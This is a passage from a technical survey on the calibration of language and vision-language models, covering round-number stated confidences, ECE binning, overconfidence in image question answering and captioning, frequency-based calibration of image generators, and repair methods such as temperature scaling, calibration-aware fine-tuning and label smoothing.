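The prompt used with the combined reward, which told the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, accounts for little of the improvement in calibration. Giving the same prompt to the model trained for correctness lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out after training with the combined reward raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward and also uses the confidence that a model states about its reasoning.

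### Round numbers

When asked to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, models rarely use more than a small part of the scale. Dai and Wang measured this in six models.

| Model | Most frequent number | Share of answers with it | Share of those that were right | Different numbers used | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 28 | 0.11 |
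| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 24 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 19 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 17 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 15 | 0.17 |

Three confidence values accounted for 78% to 92% of each model's answers. Rounding doesn't by itself cause miscalibration. If a model rounded true chances between 65% and 75% to 70%, about 70% of those answers would still be right, provided the chances were spread evenly across that range. The stated confidence would lose resolution, because a 66% chance and a 74% chance would both be reported as 70%. The overconfidence in the table comes from which round numbers the models use.

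Because models tend to state round numbers, ECE depends heavily on the bins. With ten equal-width bins, 95 and 100 share a bin, and 90 falls on its edge. Equal-mass bins are no better, because if a model states 95 for 42% of its answers, those answers fill about four of ten bins, and which bin each one goes in depends only on their order in the file. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty and 0.051 with ten equal-mass bins, all from the same answers. Giving each common number its own bin and pooling the rare ones would avoid both problems.

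Changing the scale to 0 to 20 lowered ECE slightly, from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini. On this scale, the two kinds of bins gave almost the same ECE for GPT-5.2. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the stated numbers were still multiples of five. Dai and Wang suspect that models write round numbers because these are common in the training text, and they found that the token probabilities of two open models were concentrated on multiples of five.

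Those probabilities can also be used to avoid the rounding. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) averages the numbers a model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the one it wrote. If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and the second is always 5, the confidence is 91%. On four classification tasks with Qwen3 32B, the written numbers took at most 12 different values, while the averages took at least 630. In one example, an operator who wanted 98% accuracy had to set aside 39.7% of the cases when using the written numbers and 28.1% when using the averages. But this method needs the token probabilities, and people often ask a model to state its confidence because they don't have them.

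## Calibration of models that read or generate images

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. Researchers can measure its calibration with the same confidence scores and ECE they use for a language model, because a question such as "What is the dog holding?" has a right answer. Image generators are harder to assess because a prompt such as "a doctor" has many acceptable results and no single correct one.

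### Errors of seeing and errors of knowing

In visual question answering, each pair of an image and a question counts as one item in the ECE. A wrong answer can have two different causes. Suppose a user photographs a wine bottle and asks which country the wine comes from. The model may misread the label, or read the region correctly but not know which country it is in. If it has an 80% chance of reading the label correctly and then a 90% chance of knowing the region's country, its chance of being right is 72%, plus a small chance that a mistake still leads to the right country. An ECE computed on the final answers does not show which step the model is overconfident about.

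*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains models to state two confidences, one in what they see and one in their reasoning, and combines them with a harmonic mean. For the wine bottle, this would give 0.85, well above the product of 0.72. If the combined confidence is a calibrated probability, the two stated confidences therefore cannot both be.

A model can also answer a question about an image without using the image. Most bananas are yellow, so a model asked about the colour of a banana can usually be right without using the photograph. To test for this, Xiao and colleagues removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, and compared Qwen3-VL-4B's average stated confidence with and without the images.

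| Version of the model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| Trained with the correctness-and-Brier reward | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| Trained to state two confidences | 0.834 | 0.218 |

The first version stated about 70% confidence in answers to problems it could not see. It got only 49% of the original problems right, so its confidence was too high even with the images. In a fuller design for medical images, *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) varies both whether the image is present and whether the text is intact, which helps separate reliance on the image from reliance on the wording.

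A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence depends on its reading of the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that the VL-Calibration method lowered ECE but did not improve two measures of how well stated confidence tracks the model's own description and reasoning. The link was weakest for the visual part. A model could lower its ECE by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, without checking whether it has misread a particular image.

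### Measurements on questions about images

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the most extreme result. It tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set about everyday photographs. The model's token-based confidence averaged 0.999 and was at least 0.9 for every answer, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. Its ECE was 0.443, the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy. The confidences of SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model, were more widely spread, and its ECE was 0.228.

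*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) makes a broader comparison of five models on four sets of questions, computing ECE with ten bins for three confidence scores. Four of the models answered both directly and after step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the change for Qwen3-VL-8B when it reasoned first.

| Test | Accuracy | Sequence probability of the answer | P(True) | Agreement among ten samples |
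|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.061 → 0.170 | 0.198 → 0.260 | 0.143 → 0.103 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.199 → 0.270 | 0.330 → 0.382 | 0.227 → 0.217 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert questions) | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.485 → 0.525 | 0.528 → 0.384 | 0.528 → 0.336 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.214 → 0.224 | 0.326 → 0.233 | 0.242 → 0.135 |

Reasoning raised the ECE of sequence probability in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and test, and lowered the ECE of agreement in all 16. Sampling settings differed between models, with temperatures from 0.7 to 1.0, so the agreement figures are more useful for comparing answers with and without reasoning than for comparing models.

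Welch and colleagues' explanation is that the reasoning usually reaches an answer before the model formally gives it. The probability of the final answer then mostly measures whether it matches the reasoning, which it nearly always does. To test this, they took 3,900 OK-VQA questions, masked the answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They measured how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sequence probability scored 0.498 without reasoning, 0.141 with it, and 0.475 after masking. Masking the same number of random tokens gave only 0.210. These results are good evidence for the explanation, but they concern ranking, and masking might not improve ECE as much.

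A model's stated confidence can be just as far off. Before further training, the two smaller Qwen3-VL models that Xiao and colleagues tested had average ECEs of 0.421 (4B) and 0.401 (8B) over thirteen tests. The paper's text gives 0.204 for the 8B model, but its thirteen individual results average 0.401. The 4B model's ECE ranged from 0.022 on A-OKVQA, a set of everyday questions where it answered 84% correctly, to 0.794 on competition mathematics, where it answered 17% correctly. We would expect this pattern from a model that states high confidence regardless of difficulty.

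*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that models built to reason about images, such as OpenAI's o3, had lower ECEs than other vision-language models. This was true even on two mathematics tests where accuracy was similar, so differences in accuracy do not fully explain the differences in ECE. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* found that three model families with 2 to 38 billion parameters were overconfident on medical images, and that neither greater size nor different prompts removed the overconfidence.

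### Confidence in the objects a caption mentions

A caption makes several claims at once, so a researcher can score each object it mentions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with those known to be in the image. One version is

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{objects mentioned that are not in the image}}{\text{objects mentioned}}$$

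The accuracy over the objects a model mentions is $1 - \mathrm{CHAIR}_i$, where $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is the hallucination rate. Computing ECE over these objects also requires a confidence for each one, such as the probability the model gave to its name.

| | Objects mentioned | Not in the image | CHAIR | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 600 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
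| After tuning | 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Tuning has halved the hallucination rate and doubled the overconfidence.

The probability a captioning model gives a word doesn't directly measure whether the object is in the image. After "a dog on a", the model might give "beach" a probability of only 0.4 because it could equally well have mentioned the towel. *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness* (2023) takes the lowest or the average probability of the tokens in an object's name, and finds a threshold above which at least 99% of objects are correct. It also shows that the annotations miss some objects, so a correct mention can count as a hallucination. *Quality-agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People with Vision Impairment* (2023) computes ECE for every word by comparing captions with reference captions, which can penalise a correct description that uses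 different words.

POPE, a test from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a bench in the image?", which avoids the problem of wording. The model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" give a confidence directly.

For yes-or-no questions, ECE computed separately for each correct answer does not measure calibration. A model that always says "yes" with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its ECE would be 0.20 on the cases where the correct answer is "yes" and 0.80 on the cases where it is "no". *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) computed ECE this way for 13,077 judgements by Qwen3-VL-8B about common ground between two speakers with different maps. When the model saw both maps, its ECE was 0.174 overall, 0.094 on the "yes" cases and 0.403 on the "no" cases. The model's confident errors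 were therefore concentrated in the "no" cases.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, measured stated confidence on POPE. On the version with randomly chosen absent objects, ECE was 0.070 for InternVL2-8B and 0.412 for Qwen2-VL-7B. The study treated the answer with the higher stated confidence as the model's choice, and by this measure Qwen2-VL was right only 11% of the time, far below chance. This may be because the model often stated the same confidence for "yes" and "no", and ties counted as errors. Qwen2-VL's ECE is therefore hard to compare with figures from other studies.

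### Preference tuning against visual hallucination

Developers can use preference tuning to make a vision-language model describe images more accurately. They collect pairs of responses to the same image, one accurate and one containing errors, and train the model to prefer the accurate one. According to the survey *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Fact-RLHF was the first to do this with a reward model. Later methods mostly use DPO. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023) introduced an early example, HA-DPO, which used about 16,000 pairs built from 2,000 images.

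Software can now produce the pairs in bulk. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, trained on 180,000 pairs. Some of the rejected responses came from a model given a weakened version of the image, which makes it more likely to describe what such images usually contain. The others were good responses into which a language model had inserted errors.

Such data have an advantage over ordinary chat preferences because the preferred response is supposed to be the accurate one, so tuning on them might improve accuracy. But DPO still rewards a wider margin between the two responses, however likely the model is to be right, so confidence could rise faster than accuracy.

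Qiu and colleagues found that ordinary DPO learned easy pairs much better than hard ones and weakened the model's general abilities. To correct this, they multiply $\beta$ by a factor between 1 and 2, with higher values for easier pairs. This keeps the model closer to the reference model on the pairs it has least to learn from, and slows the growth of their margins. It might also limit overconfidence, but the benchmarks they describe measure hallucination and general ability rather than calibration.

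Studies usually report error rates. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used open model, with three preference-tuned versions on POPE.

| Version | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.3% | 84.3 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 81.7% | 80.0 |
| SENTINEL | 85.0% | 83.8 |
| AVES-DPO | 85.4% | 83.7 |

F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes"). In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), precision rose from 89.9% to 90.6% after standard DPO, and recall fell from 79.1% to 78.1%. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions, so these figures imply that the model's share of "yes" answers fell from 44.0% to 43.1%. The model hallucinated slightly less, partly because it said "yes" less often. These changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. None of these measures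 uses the model's confidence, so a model that makes its errors at 60% confidence gets the same score as one that makes them at 99%.

*SAVOR* (2026) is an exception because its reward for reducing visual hallucination includes a Brier penalty and a bonus for lowering ECE. It shows that developers can train for both less hallucination and better calibration, but it does not isolate the effect of ordinary preference tuning on calibration.

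No published study seems to report ECE for the same vision-language model before and after ordinary preference tuning. The closest is a side experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who trained Qwen2-VL with supervised fine-tuning and then SimPO (a relative of DPO that uses no reference model) on a public set of AI-generated preferences about images. Calibration on the hardest POPE questions did not improve. The model's ECE on those questions was already 0.477, so the experiment is a poor test of whether preference tuning would damage a well-calibrated model.

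*Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration at an earlier stage than preference tuning. It compared three models before and after visual fine-tuning, using multiple-choice questions from MMBench and the probabilities of the answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.2% → 74.1% | 0.448 → 0.757 | 0.118 → 0.075 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 63.6% → 74.1% | 0.423 → 0.836 | 0.235 → 0.101 |
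| Qwen-VL | 74.2% → 76.2% | 0.604 → 0.755 | 0.137 → 0.079 |

Confidence rose sharply, as it does in text models, but ECE fell because all three models had started out underconfident. On the other question sets, ECE improved more often than it worsened. Some of the initial underconfidence may reflect uncertainty about the reply format, as in base language models. The early LLaVA models were also not base models in the usual sense, because their first stage of training only fitted a connection between an image encoder and Vicuna, an already fine-tuned language model. The table therefore shows that tuning need not raise ECE, but it provides no evidence about preference tuning.

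### Why a generated image has no convenient probability

Most image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise $x_T$ and remove a little of it at each of $T$ steps until they reach a finished image $x_0$. The probability density of that image is

$$p(x_0 \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, \text{prompt})\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

Each factor is easy to compute, but the integral runs over every sequence of noisy images that could have ended in $x_0$. No computer can evaluate it exactly for an image with a million pixels, so training uses a bound on it instead. One can estimate the density using a version of the process without random steps, but this requires running the network many times for each image.

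Even an exact density would be of little use as a confidence, because a density can exceed 1 and changes if the software stores pixel values on a different scale. It also belongs to one exact arrangement of pixels, so making one pixel slightly brighter gives a different image of the same dog. Text has the same problem, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings that give the same answer, but the problem is far worse for images because the number of ways to draw a dog is practically unlimited.

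### Frequencies from repeated sampling

The solution is also similar. A researcher generates many images from one prompt, uses a classifier to sort them into a few classes, and counts the images in each class. The classifier acts as the collapsing function, which maps different outputs to one meaning. *DefaultShift* (2026), a study of image generators modified to run faster, uses a vision-language model to assign each object one of eleven colours or the label "unclear", and excludes the unclear images when computing each colour's share.

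Suppose a generator produces 50 images from the prompt "a family's pet". The classifier finds 38 dogs, 9 cats and 1 rabbit, and cannot identify the animal in the other 2. The table compares the shares among the 48 clear images with two invented populations.

| Animal | Images | Share | Share of household pets | Share of pet photographs online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 38 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
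| Cat | 9 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Other | 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The share of dogs in the generator's images is 0.29 higher than among household pets, but only 0.04 higher than in online photographs. If the true share were 0.50, the share in 48 images would have a standard deviation of 0.07, so chance is very unlikely to explain the first gap but could easily explain the second. The same 50 images therefore show bad miscalibration for one population and are compatible with good calibration for the other. None of the images is wrong. A claim about the generator's calibration is meaningful only for a specified population.

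*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) defines calibration as a match between the average of some statistic over a model's samples and a target value. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) lets the user set the target, which need not match the real world. For example, a user can ask for equal numbers of men and women among images of doctors. The paper also points out the need to match combinations of attributes. If 25 of 50 doctors are women and 25 are under 40, both shares may be on target even though every woman is under 40 and every man is 40 or older.

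One prompt gives only a few frequencies, so a reliability diagram needs many prompts. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 captioned photographs and generates 50 images from each caption. For each caption, the confidence is the share of generated images in the most common class, and the prediction counts as correct if the real photograph belongs to that class. If the confidence is about 0.80 for 100 of the captions but the prediction is correct for only 60 of them, the generator is overconfident by 0.20 in that bin. The researcher can then compute ECE with the usual formula, treating the photographs as representative of the population.

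Some prompts have a right answer, so a researcher can check whether the image matches the prompt. *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) tested five generators on 30 architectural subjects, such as Corinthian capitals, with four images per subject from each generator. Depending on the generator, all four images were correct for 27% to 40% of the subjects, and all four were wrong for 20% to 63%.

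These figures measure accuracy, because the share of images that match the prompt is the generator's success rate. Confidence has to be calculated from the images without reference to the right answer, for example as the share that agree with each other. If nine of ten images for "a Corinthian capital" show an Ionic one, the generator has a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong style. If the ten images show many different styles, it is wrong with low confidence. With four images per prompt, the share that agree can take only a few values, so a calibration study would need more images per prompt.

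### Less variety after preference tuning

Developers tune image generators on preferences much as they tune language models, using either a reward model that scores finished images or a version of DPO. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this can make a generator's images too similar, which it calls preference mode collapse, and introduces a benchmark to measure the loss of diversity. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) describes the same problem and argues that most work on reinforcement learning for image generators has overlooked it. Image generators can also lack diversity before preference tuning because they cover too little of their training data.

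The tilt that sharpens a language model's answers would explain the effect, because with a small $\beta$ it can turn raters' mild preference for dogs into a model that generates almost only images of dogs. However, no published study seems to compare class frequencies with a stated population before and after preference tuning, and a loss of variety alone does not show whether calibration got worse.

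Suppose a generator draws yellow bananas in 70% of its images before tuning and in 95% after. This loss of variety removes an error of 0.25 if the prompt is "a ripe banana" and 95% of ripe bananas are yellow. The same loss creates an error of 0.25 if the prompt is "a banana" and only 70% of all bananas are yellow.

Images can also become less varied without changing the measured frequencies. If every dog becomes a golden retriever facing the camera, the images look monotonous, but the shares of dogs, cats and rabbits stay the same. A classifier that sorts by breed instead of species would detect the change.

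## Methods for restoring calibration

A tuned model is often overconfident because its probabilities have become too concentrated, so the simplest repair is to spread them out again. Temperature scaling does this after training, without changing the model's weights. It divides each logit $u_i$ by a constant $\tau$ before the softmax, as a sampling temperature does, but $\tau$ is fitted to make confidence match accuracy.

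Suppose a model gives four options logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0. Its confidence in the first option is 0.83 at temperature $\tau = 1$ and 0.51 at $\tau = 2.5$. Dividing the logits by a positive number preserves the ranking of the options, so accuracy stays the same as long as the developer uses the new temperature only to compute confidence, not to sample text.

Developers usually choose the $\tau$ that gives the lowest average loss on a set of questions with known answers. For example, if the logits on a two-option test always differ by 3, the model's confidence is always 0.95. If the model is right 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when confidence is 0.80, which requires a difference of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The best temperature is therefore 3/1.39, or about 2.2.

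In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried temperature scaling on an early RLHF model. The model looked very miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. They described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

The formula for the RLHF optimum shows when the repair would be exact. Tuning adds $r/\beta$ to the log-probability of each answer, and dividing by $\tau$ recovers the reference model only if

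$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = (\tau - 1)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

For temperature scaling to work, the reward has to favour the answers that the reference model already favoured, in the same proportions. The success of a temperature of 2.5 suggests that tuning had mostly sharpened the model's existing preferences among answers on those tasks. If a reward had promoted a popular misconception over the reference model's first choice, no temperature would have restored their original order.

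### Limits of a single temperature

A single temperature can fail when subjects differ in difficulty. Suppose the model in the two-option example is right on 80% of geography questions but only 60% of law questions, with a confidence of 0.95 in both. Calibration requires a temperature of 2.2 for geography and 7.4 for law. Fitting one temperature to an equal mix of the two gives a temperature of 3.5 and a confidence of 0.70 in both subjects. The pooled ECE is zero, but the model is underconfident by 0.10 in geography and overconfident by 0.10 in law.

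*BaseCal* (Tan et al.) tested how well a temperature fitted on one set of factual questions works on another, using four sets. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE was 0.089 higher on average when the temperature was fitted on a different set. A developer who knows the subject of each question can fit a separate temperature for each subject, but this requires labelled answers in every subject.

Temperature scaling also cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same logits. In the geography example, the 80 right answers and the 20 wrong ones all move from 0.95 to the same new value. With two options, temperature never changes how confidence ranks the answers, so AUROC stays the same, but with more options the ranking can change. For example, before scaling, a question with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 on two options and almost nothing on the others ranks below one with 0.64 on the first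 option and 0.12 on each of three others. At $\tau = 2$, the first question has a confidence of 0.55 and the second 0.43.

The matrix scaling that Sahoo used is more flexible, but it has more numbers to fit and can change the model's answers.

### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

Another approach is to train the model further. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao and colleagues did this with four tuned models, chosen partly because they were badly calibrated. They trained each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), then tested it on 2,000 others from the same sources. They also tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in training, to see whether any improvement carried over. The paper lists one of the four models, Vicuna, as tuned with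 RLHF, but its developers used only SFT, so only three had been preference-tuned.

Their first method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), uses the ordinary SFT loss on the answer letter:

$$L_{\text{CFT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Their second, regularised CFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the question and adds a penalty for miscalibration with weight $\lambda$. Computing the penalty requires a target confidence for every question, which the researchers estimate in a loop:

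1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its chosen option.
2. Find the share of right answers in each bin.
3. Set the target for the chosen option to that share, and divide the rest among the other options without changing their order.
4. Train the model on the SFT loss plus $\lambda$ times the squared difference between its probabilities and the targets, then start again.

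For example, if the model is right on 74% of the questions in its top bin, the penalty pulls a confidence of 0.94 in that bin towards 0.74, whether or not the answer is right. One weakness is that these targets are based on accuracy on the training questions. If the model memorises those questions, it will get nearly all of them right and the targets will rise towards 1.

The table gives top-answer ECE with ten bins. The first figure in each cell is for questions from the training sources, and the second is for ARC-Challenge.

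| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | CFT | Regularised CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 | 0.090 / 0.081 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 | 0.047 / 0.067 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 | 0.099 / 0.078 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 | 0.098 / 0.073 |

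CFT had the lowest error on familiar sources for all four models. The best result, 0.024, came from the plain SFT loss without the loop. The researchers left out the penalty because they found it made little difference to CFT. The proper-loss argument predicts this low error for questions like those in training.

CFT's advantage over temperature scaling is less clear elsewhere. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did better for Vicuna, the two methods were practically tied for Llama, and CFT was much better for the other two models. On classwise ECE, which measures calibration for each option letter separately, temperature scaling beat CFT for all four models on familiar sources (e.g. 0.034 against 0.058 for Llama). The temperature scaling result of 0.113 for Llama also looks high for a temperature fitted on similar questions, so a better fit might have narrowed the gap.

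Accuracy rose after CFT, by 1 to 4 percentage points on familiar sources and by 2 to 9 on ARC-Challenge. When GPT-4 compared replies from before and after CFT, it chose the later ones 46% to 62% of the time, so CFT appears to have preserved the effects of preference tuning on conversation.

Regularised CFT raised accuracy on familiar sources by 17 to 23 points, which is surprisingly large for 3,000 questions. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy was at most 0.2 points above CFT's for any model. Overlap between the training and test questions could produce this pattern, so the gain is weak evidence of new knowledge.

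The penalty itself did less than its name suggests. The table shows results for Llama on familiar sources at different weights.

| Weight λ | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.8 | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.088 | 0.154 | 0.090 | 0.018 | 0.0002 |
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 84.1% | 83.4% | 43.7% | 24.8% |

At $\lambda = 1$, the setting used in the main results, ECE was about the same as with no penalty and accuracy was six points lower. Olmo 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. Larger weights reduced ECE, but mostly by making the model guess. With the penalty alone, the model's accuracy and confidence were both one quarter, so it was perfectly calibrated but useless.

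### Whether accuracy can rule out calibration

Xiao and colleagues explain these results by dividing models into two groups. They define a target model $\pi^*$ as the most accurate model whose ECE is zero. A model less accurate than $\pi^*$ is calibratable, meaning that it could reach zero ECE without losing accuracy, while a more accurate model is non-calibratable because it could reach zero ECE only by losing accuracy. They place most preference-tuned models in the calibratable group and models trained with the fuller loss in the non-calibratable group.

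The theory measures how far a model's option probabilities $\hat p$ are from those of the target model, $p^*$, with $k$ options:

$$\mathrm{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|p^*_j(x) - \hat p_j(x)\big|$$

They prove that classwise ECE never exceeds this distance and that, for any accuracy, some model with that accuracy has a distance of at most $2\,|\mathrm{ACC}(\pi^*) - \mathrm{ACC}(\pi)|$. For example, if the target model has an accuracy of 60%, some model with 50% accuracy has a classwise ECE of at most 0.2. The second result only guarantees that such a model exists, so the error of a badly tuned model can be well above the bound.

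By definition, any model more accurate than $\pi^*$ has a positive ECE. A serious objection to the theory is that such a model need not exist. For example, the Llama model after regularised CFT has an accuracy of 83.4%. If we keep all its choices but set its confidence to 0.834 in every chosen option and 0.055 in each of the other three, accuracy is still 83.4% and top-answer ECE is zero. The same method works for any model that does better than chance.

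The theorems concern classwise ECE, and a model may be more reliable when it picks A than when it picks D. A slightly finer correction accounts for this by grouping questions by the letter the model picks and giving each letter the share of questions in that group on which it is the right answer. When the model picks B, for example, the probabilities might be 0.80 for B, 0.10 for A, 0.06 for C and 0.04 for D. The whole list of probabilities is then calibrated. The model's choices change only if another letter is right more often than the one it picked, and any such change raises accuracy.

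The most accurate model can therefore be calibrated, and the non-calibratable group is empty. The theorems on the distance between models already assume that a model can represent any distribution, so there is no theoretical reason to exclude such a correction. The correction preserves accuracy but reduces resolution, because confidence now takes at most four values and is less useful for finding errors. Correcting confidence bin by bin would preserve more of that resolution.

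Adding the question text to the loss made the models more accurate but left them overconfident, and the penalty lowered their ECE substantially only when it also removed much of their accuracy. This trade-off is a limit of this penalty. Applying temperature scaling after regularised CFT would test whether the models themselves are hard to calibrate, but the paper reports no such result.

### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

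*Know When You're Wrong* applies the same idea to more kinds of task. It starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and trains three copies for 1,600 steps each, one with SFT, one with GRPO and one with DPO. All three train on the same 35,000 examples, drawn from the same seven benchmarks as the test questions. Confidence is the renormalised probability of the label for classification tasks and P(True) for mathematics and trivia. The table gives averages over the seven tasks, with ECE computed using ten equal-mass bins.

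| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT removed about four fifths of the calibration error and also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which temperature scaling seldom does. In the fifth bin on TriviaQA, for example, average confidence fell from 1.000 to 0.457 after SFT, while accuracy went from 45% to 44%.

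GRPO and DPO both ended with a lower ECE than the starting model, although the paper's abstract describes them as degrading the reliability of confidence. Most of GRPO's improvement came from accuracy, which rose by 2.4 percentage points while ECE fell by 0.028. Only DPO lowered AUROC. The results therefore show that the methods failed to correct the starting model's overconfidence, not that they increased it.

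The DPO copy also represents ordinary preference tuning poorly, because no person compared any responses. The rejected response was a random wrong label on classification tasks and an empty string on mathematics and trivia. A model can learn to prefer an answer over an empty string without learning anything about which answers are right.

For mathematics and trivia, the researchers used self-distillation, training the SFT copy on correct answers the model itself had written. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered it to 83.1%, probably because those solutions reasoned in a different style. The researchers also trained the model to judge a mixture of its right and wrong answers, so SFT applied a proper loss directly to the "Yes" and "No" that P(True) depends on.

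The repair made the model's confidence more useful for decisions. In a system that looks up documents when confidence is below a threshold, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31% with the original model. After SFT, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%, so an operator could choose how cautious the system should be. But the model had trained on all the test tasks, so it is unknown whether the calibration would carry over to new kinds of questions. It is also unknown whether the model would remain as good at conversation.

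### Label smoothing

Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence during SFT. Ordinary training gives the correct token a target probability of 1. Label smoothing takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of that and spreads it evenly over all $K$ possible tokens:

$$\text{target}_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[i = y] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With four options and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the target is 0.925 for the right option and 0.025 for each of the others. Pushing a probability all the way to 1 no longer lowers the loss.

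If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, this loss is lowest when the model assigns it a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon/K$ rather than $q$. This is 0.475 when $q$ is 0.5 and 0.925 when $q$ is 1. Label smoothing therefore pushes a model towards slight underconfidence, which helps only if something else is pushing it towards overconfidence.

Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned three base models on three instruction data sets, with and without label smoothing of 0.1. The table shows the models' ECE on MMLU.

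| Instruction data | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy on MMLU changed by about one percentage point at most. ECE also fell in every comparison on HellaSwag and on ARC-Easy, another set of science questions. However, the HellaSwag figures for Mistral and Gemma after Alpaca training are identical, probably because of a copying error.

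Smoothing helped less in the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to their large vocabularies and small internal representations, which limit how much probability the models can concentrate on one token. This limits how overconfident they can become, so there is less for smoothing to correct.

These experiments stop at SFT, so they don't show whether the benefit remains after preference tuning. Applying label smoothing afterwards seems to help much less. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, it lowered ECE on familiar sources only from 0.195 to 0.190 for Llama and from 0.201 to 0.187 for Mistral, although it helped Olmo 2 more. Capping the margin in DPO is a more direct way to limit overconfidence at the preference stage.

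### Using the base model as a guide

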